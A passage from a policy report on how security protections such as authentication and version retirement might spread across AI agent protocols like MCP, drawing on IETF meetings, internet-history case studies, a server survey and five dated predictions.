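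The discussion also involved commercial interests. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, an article in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, describes rival proposals from companies that run parts of the domain name system. Verisign wants to add two new kinds of DNS record for agents. Identity Digital, which says it runs more than 34 million domains, proposes to give each agent a lasting identity backed by an accountable party. Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote Identity Digital's proposal, argued at both Vienna meetings that the IETF should settle who answers for an agent. His argument is sound whoever employs him, but his case shows why critics doubt that participants speak only for themselves.

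On 31 August another Area Director, Roman Danyliw, blocked DAWN's draft charter, according to the ballot on the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). The draft limited discovery to a local network, a single organisation, or exchanges between organisations. Danyliw asked what this excluded, a fair question because exchanges between organisations could cover most of the internet.

By 22 October the IETF had ended the block by approving a charter and listing DAWN as an active group. The charter focuses on how a program can discover the public properties of AI resources before using them. A single director had been able to block the work, as a lead maintainer could in MCP, but the director had to publish the reasons and could not hold the post for life.

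### San Francisco, November 2026

Agents were a recurring theme at the next IETF meeting, in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups on what an OAuth client identifier refers to. It may identify a piece of software or one running copy of it, and people have not always been precise about which they mean. If Ana's travel agent creates a second agent to find a hotel, the hotel has to know which of the two agents a permission covers.

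Another BoF, called AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do and on whose authority they do it. The IETF agenda listed the difference between logging and auditing, the privacy of the records, and examples from private users and companies. It set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible group.

Flanagan warns that such records could reveal more than ordinary web tracking does. A list of airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip, but an agent's instructions might also show that the traveller has a medical condition and a limited budget, and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Flanagan also points out that an agent can prove it is authorized to take an action without revealing who authorized it. A protocol could therefore require proof of authorization in every request without requiring the user's name.

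These sessions may affect MCP more than a new IETF agent protocol would, because MCP already relies on OAuth. If the OAuth group makes a protection mandatory, MCP's maintainers can adopt it by referring to the new document. But the IETF cannot require them to, and they could decline or apply the protection only to servers that implement authorization, which is optional in MCP.

### What governments and other bodies could require

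The IETF and the AAIF are two of many organisations working on AI standards. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) also lists the W3C, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and several industry groups, but finds less duplication than one might expect. For example, one IETF group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. It does not try to enforce those preferences or identify the programs that collect the content. Another group, Web Bot Auth, is working on identification.

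At the W3C, which develops web standards, a community group on agent protocols met several times in the autumn of 2025, according to W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025). Community groups can publish specifications, but these are not W3C standards. The ITU, a United Nations agency in which governments have a formal role, has begun to develop standards for AI agents. One participant in the agentproto meeting urged the IETF to use the ITU's work.

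In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to promote the trusted adoption of agents and secure American dominance in the technology. So far the initiative has supported a concept paper on how agents prove their identity and authority, and has asked for public comments on agent security. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so the operator of an MCP server would have to follow a NIST guideline on logins only if a law, a contract or another agency's order required it.

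Procurement rules could push MCP services to be more secure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies and large companies could require independent verification or certification of critical MCP servers, following the model of the 2015 White House memorandum that required HTTPS on federal websites. An agency with such a rule would not need the lead maintainers' permission to reject a service that leaves personal records open, even though the MCP specification allows this.

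A buyer can more easily require something that a protocol already defines. An agency could require a login now, because MCP specifies how one works. It would have more trouble requiring proof that a person approved each payment, since suppliers have no common format for such proof and might each invent their own. A procurement rule also binds only suppliers that want the contract.

Governments have also backed the wrong protocol. In the 1980s the main competitor to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which ISO developed with what is now the ITU's standards arm. The European Community, national telephone administrations, and large manufacturers including IBM endorsed it. But OSI's committees wrote detailed specifications before working versions existed, and their compromises made the protocols so complex that products from different makers had trouble connecting.

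TCP/IP already worked and was spreading quickly. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP, and American and European rules that required OSI gradually lost their force. The certificate format that TLS uses today is a surviving part of OSI. An agency that required logins on MCP servers would be in a better position than the governments that backed OSI, because its suppliers could use a protocol they already run.

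## What the cases share and what they predict for agent protocols

How far a login requirement for MCP would spread depends on conditions that varied widely among earlier protocols. The table compares eight attempts either to add protection to something people already used or to remove a version that had become unsafe.

| Case | Years from specification to majority use | Cost to adopters | Benefit to a lone adopter | Gatekeeper | Mandate | Fallback allowed |
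|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | About 17 (2000 to 2017, by page loads) | High, later almost nothing | Protects its own visitors | Browser makers | Card payments, US federal sites | Yes, but Chrome now asks first |
| STARTTLS for email | About 15 (1999 to 2014, by Gmail's outgoing mail) | Low | Works with every server that already has it | Large mail providers | None until Google's 2024 rules | Yes |
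| MTA-STS | Not reached after 8 | Moderate, easy to get wrong | Some, since Google and Microsoft obey policies | Large mail providers | None | Yes, without a policy |
| IPsec on every device | Never reached | High, mainly for keys | Only between an owner's own sites | None | IETF rule for IPv6 devices | Yes |
| DNSSEC signing | Not reached after 28 | Moderate, with a risk of outages | Small until more resolvers check | None worldwide | Dutch public bodies, with exceptions | Yes, for unsigned names |
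| RPKI records | About 13 (2011 to 2024, from the launch of a hosted service) | Low | Grows once large networks check | None, though a few carriers matter most | None | Yes, for addresses without records |
| Safer OAuth rules | Unknown | Changes to apps and servers | Protects a provider's own users | Each large provider, for its own apps | IETF rule that nobody enforces | Often |
| Removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | 9 (from known weakness to removal by most major browsers) | Low, except for neglected systems | Protects the browser's users | Browser makers | Card industry | Temporarily |

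The fastest changes came from organisations that controlled many endpoints. Yahoo and Outlook probably caused most of the three-week jump in Gmail's encrypted outgoing mail, and PCExtreme signed nearly all its .com, .net and .org names in ten days. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points to the same pattern in QUIC, where large operators reconfigured all their servers almost at once, while people who ran their own servers took years to upgrade.

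Low cost helped adoption but was not enough, as MTA-STS shows. Mandates worked best when the issuer could withhold something, as Google does when it rejects mail. Fallback to unprotected connections explains why people remained at risk after most traffic was protected, but it doesn't explain slow adoption, because HTTPS and STARTTLS spread even though they allowed it too.

Eight cases can't separate the effects of these conditions. HTTPS had a gatekeeper, free certificates, two mandates and a benefit for lone adopters, so its history fits almost any explanation. The table also mixes units (page loads, messages, domains and address blocks), and it leaves out protocols that failed before anyone tried to repair them.

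### Does delay create a debt?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols can build up a "security deficit" that becomes more expensive to remove as adoption grows. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so an early version can spread quickly.
2. Once many people depend on that version, replacing it requires them to coordinate.
3. The safer version then has to compete with one that already works. People may also treat the price of the unsafe version as normal and refuse to pay more, even if they would have paid the higher price had there been no alternative.
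4. Developers keep supporting the old version so that nothing breaks, which gives attackers a way in.

IPv6 supports the second step. The IETF standardised it in 1998, yet it serves only about half of internet users, mainly because it is not compatible with IPv4. Security was not the main reason for the change, so coordination problems alone can delay an upgrade for decades.

HTTPS complicates the claim that security gets harder to add the longer it is delayed. The number of websites that had to switch grew enormously, but the price of a certificate fell to zero. Delay probably increases the number of people who must act, while better tools reduce the work for each of them, so the total work could rise or fall. Better tools can't undo the harm to users in the meantime.

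Bucknall and colleagues also advise treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound for agent protocols, but their evidence does not support a claim that strong. They acknowledge that they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP", and some differences between the two settings could make agent protocols easier to repair.

### Protocols that succeeded without security

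An earlier study for the Internet Architecture Board, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), found that poor security rarely stops a protocol from spreading. In its case studies, the most important factors in a protocol's success were that it met a real need and that early adopters benefited before everyone else joined. Free code helped too. Security made little difference at first, partly because attackers ignore a protocol until enough people use it. Thaler and Aboba concluded that "many successful protocols would not pass IESG review today".

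One of Thaler and Aboba's examples is WEP, an early method of encrypting Wi-Fi, which used the RC4 cipher badly. People adopted it anyway because they had no alternative and could turn it on without waiting for anyone else. WEP could not be extended, but the Wi-Fi standard could, so engineers were able to replace WEP. Some early multiplayer games attracted players at first, then failed because they had too little protection against cheating. Thaler and Aboba call the combination of security flaws and limited extensibility "deadly".

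This is compatible with the argument about debt, because a protocol can survive while its users pay for its flaws, as HTTP did.

MCP fits the 2008 findings well. It was useful to a single developer with a single tool, and its code was free. A strict login requirement in November 2024 might have slowed its spread, though nobody can test that. MCP is also extensible, as its five versions in 20 months show. But extensibility only lets maintainers publish a correction; it doesn't ensure that people adopt it. STARTTLS was an extension too, and some mail servers still fall back to plain text.

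### Why OSI lost

OSI was the governments' preferred alternative to TCP/IP, but it lost. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* blames the defeat on rules that gave every interested party a say in the design. Computer engineers wanted packets to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted something closer to a telephone circuit. The committees included both options, which made the standard larger and more complex. OSI's defeat therefore may not be a warning against demanding too much at the start.

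Manufacturers also had to buy paper copies of OSI standards, whereas they could implement TCP/IP for free. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to use OSI in all computers bought after August 1990, but OSI still failed. The governments' motives were only partly technical. According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), they regarded the internet as a non-standard American technology.

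Chiappa (2013), recalling the events on an internet history mailing list, thought that IEEE Spectrum's account overemphasized committees. TCP/IP already had more users, and a larger network is more useful because its users can reach more people.

Neither explanation involves security, so the OSI case is weak evidence against requiring logins. It is stronger evidence against requiring protections that nobody has built yet. Chiappa's explanation also suggests that a safer rival to MCP would struggle because MCP already has users.

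*AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer parallel. KQML and FIPA-ACL, two languages for software agents that predate today's AI models, defined in detail what it meant for one agent to request something from another or inform it of something. But they lacked verifiable identity and a way to find agents across the internet, and they remained largely research prototypes.

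Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, cite OSI as a reason not to impose one agent protocol on everyone. They prefer a few minimal standards built on existing web technology, and warn against relying on software that translates between protocols, because it can become outdated and gives attackers another target.

### Planning the change

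ARPANET's contractors all had to adopt TCP/IP on the same day in 1983 to stay connected. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, calls such a switch a "flag day" and considers it impractical once many organisations are involved. The usual alternative is to run the old and new versions side by side for a time.

That has two dangers. The longer the overlap lasts, the more people may install the old version. Supporting both also leaves users open to downgrade attacks. Thaler recommends that a transition plan cover six things:

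- what people currently run
- why each party would want to change
- the phases, and what must happen before each begins
- how to measure progress
- what to do if the change fails
- how to inform the people affected and hear their objections

Removal can depend on a date or on use falling below a set level. MCP's removal policy covers individual features, but according to Wang and colleagues, the specification sets no date for retiring old versions of the protocol.

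### How quickly MCP servers change

Software companies responded quickly to the July 2026 version of MCP, which removed the opening handshake. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that infrastructure providers and SDK maintainers announced support within days, and that some had working products. The old and new versions are incompatible, and *MCP Went Stateless, and the Whole Network Shipped It in Three Days* (Lane, 2026) says that supporting only one of them will break something.

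Deployed servers changed much more slowly. Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 remote servers at random from the official MCP registry. On 24 October and again on 24 November, they sent each one an opening message in the new format and another in the old.

| Version that the server supported | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New only | 29 | 26 |
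| Unknown, because of a login, a failed connection or another response | 374 | 451 |

Among servers that revealed a version, the share limited to the old format fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. An outage at a single host caused part of that fall by hiding 46 old servers in November. The researchers could classify 422 of the old servers on both dates. Of these, 27 (6.4%) had added the new version, and 16 of those 27 shared one domain.

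Even 6.4% may be too high, because 17 of the 27 servers may already have supported the new message in October, when they responded to it by asking for a login. Excluding all servers that responded this way leaves 10 changes among 386 servers (2.6%). The survey can't show what changed behind logins, and servers that require one may be better maintained on average.

The results also illustrate Thaler's warning about long overlaps. At least 581 of the 1,000 servers first appeared in the registry after late August, about four weeks after the new version came out. At most 419 were listed earlier, so at least 80 of the 499 servers that supported only the old version in October were added after late August. Some of these may have existed before their owners listed them.

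### Where the comparison breaks down

Five differences limit what internet history can predict about agent protocols.

A few large companies make both the leading AI models and popular MCP clients. If their clients account for most use, which is likely though this report did not measure it, these companies could act as gatekeepers much earlier than browser makers did. Makers of smaller clients might not follow. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 341 MCP clients in August 2025, of which only 95 supported the HTTP transport introduced that March.

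Companies can update hosted products and SDKs within days, whereas some old web servers and firewalls stayed in place for years. But a new SDK version doesn't change a running server until the server's operator installs it.

AI coding tools may make migration easier. They helped to write most of the new servers in Stein's February 2026 sample, and could probably rewrite many of them. But someone has to use them, and the slow changes in October and November suggest that neglect is a larger obstacle than programming. Python offers a precedent, since 49 of 51 applications in another study cited by Wang and colleagues still worked with Python 2 about eight years after Python 3 appeared.

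Growth is also much faster. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official registry by August 2026, less than a year after the registry opened. Each month of delay therefore adds more servers to repair than it would have on the early internet. Because so many servers are new, better defaults could also soon cover a large share of the total.

Finally, some problems have no reliable solution yet. Nobody can specify a dependable defence against prompt injection, so free tools and mandates can't help spread one. With web encryption, engineers had a working solution long before most websites used it, and the remaining task was to get people to adopt it.

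### Five predictions

These predictions are inferences from the cases. Their thresholds are judgements, apart from the calculation in the third.

1. **Authorization will remain patchy.** At the end of 2027, at least a quarter of publicly reachable MCP servers will have no authentication, unless a major client refuses by default to connect to them. Many websites likewise kept HTTP until browsers put pressure on them. The starting point is the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found. A repeat of their survey, adapted to the new version, would refute the prediction if it found less than 25% without any such refusal. The method has to match, because samples differ greatly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the survey by Zhou and colleagues.

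2. **Protections that need both sides will lag.** At the end of 2027, fewer than a fifth of public A2A Agent Cards will carry a signature. A signature helps only if callers check it, and callers have little reason to check while few cards have one. DNSSEC has had this problem since 1997. A random sample of public cards with a fifth or more signed would refute the prediction.

3. **Old versions of MCP will persist.** On 28 July 2027, a year after the new version came out, more than a third of the servers in Wang and colleagues' sample that reveal a version will still support only the old one. Removing old versions of TLS took much longer than a year. If 6.4% of the remaining old servers changed each month, about 43% of the servers would still be limited to the old version (0.729 × 0.936⁸). At 2.6% a month, the figure would be about 59%. A result of one third or less would refute the prediction.

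4. **Open client registration will outlive its earliest removal date.** MCP's maintainers may remove Dynamic Client Registration from 28 July 2027, but it will still be in the specification at the end of that year. The card industry postponed its deadline for old encryption by two years, and browser makers delayed theirs during the pandemic. A version published by 31 December 2027 that lists the feature as "Removed" would refute this.

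5. **A gatekeeper could change this quickly.** If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI makes its main client refuse remote servers without authentication, the share of such servers in the official registry will fall by at least half within a year. Gmail's rules for bulk senders preceded a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages. A smaller fall would count against the idea that gatekeepers matter most.

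The third prediction is the most certain because it extends a measured trend by only eight months. The second is the least certain because it has no measured starting point. The fifth can be tested only if a company acts.

### Choices for protocol maintainers

MCP's maintainers could require every remote server either to use a login or to declare that it is public. A public weather service would need one extra line in its configuration. If a company forgot to protect its customer records, its server would lack that line, and clients could refuse to connect. But thousands of existing servers would break the rule on the day it took effect. The rule would also prevent oversights better than bad decisions, because a careless operator could still declare a private database public.

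They could also set a retirement date for old versions, or a level of use below which support ends, since operators otherwise have little reason to upgrade quickly. Users would then lose access to some neglected servers, and a few of those might turn out to be important, as Firefox's developers discovered in March 2020.

Another option is a public record of changes to tools. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a signed log of tool descriptions, modelled on the logs that let website owners look for false certificates. The official registry can't provide this now because its records don't contain tool definitions. The proposal is untested and would need specification work, and the log might reveal details that companies want to keep private. The log could expose a secretly rewritten description, but not the hidden copying in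 the fake Postmark server unless the description changed too.

### Choices for client makers

Client makers have the most direct influence. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that official SDKs could alert users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. A sensible sequence, based on Chrome's, would be to label servers without authentication, then ask users before connecting, and finally refuse to connect. To keep prompts rare enough that people read them, client makers could initially show them only when a user adds a new server.

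The first company to restrict what its client connects to risks losing customers to a competitor whose client still connects to everything. Thaler suggests that an independent organisation can persuade competitors to change together, as the Internet Society did for the launch of IPv6. The AAIF could do this for agents, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on its board. But this would give even more power to the companies that already control the foundation, and create extra work for small developers who had no part in the decision.

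### Choices for governments

Governments can use their purchasing power, but the OSI case is a reason for them to require results rather than a particular design. An agency could require that no service expose personal records without a login, and let suppliers choose the protocol and version. It would have to pay for checks and might lose small suppliers. Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to accept that standards can come from outside official bodies, because those standards may overtake a slower formal process.

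Public money could also pay for free security tools or reward hosting companies for each correctly protected server. Let's Encrypt protected many websites on a small budget. But payments need careful conditions, because the large Dutch operators did little more than the DNSSEC discount required.

Regular surveys would cost even less. Wang and colleagues plan to test their sample again around 24 December 2026. A government could fund the same test every few months, along with a repeat of the authentication survey. Researchers would have to handle the results carefully, because attackers could also use a list of unprotected servers.
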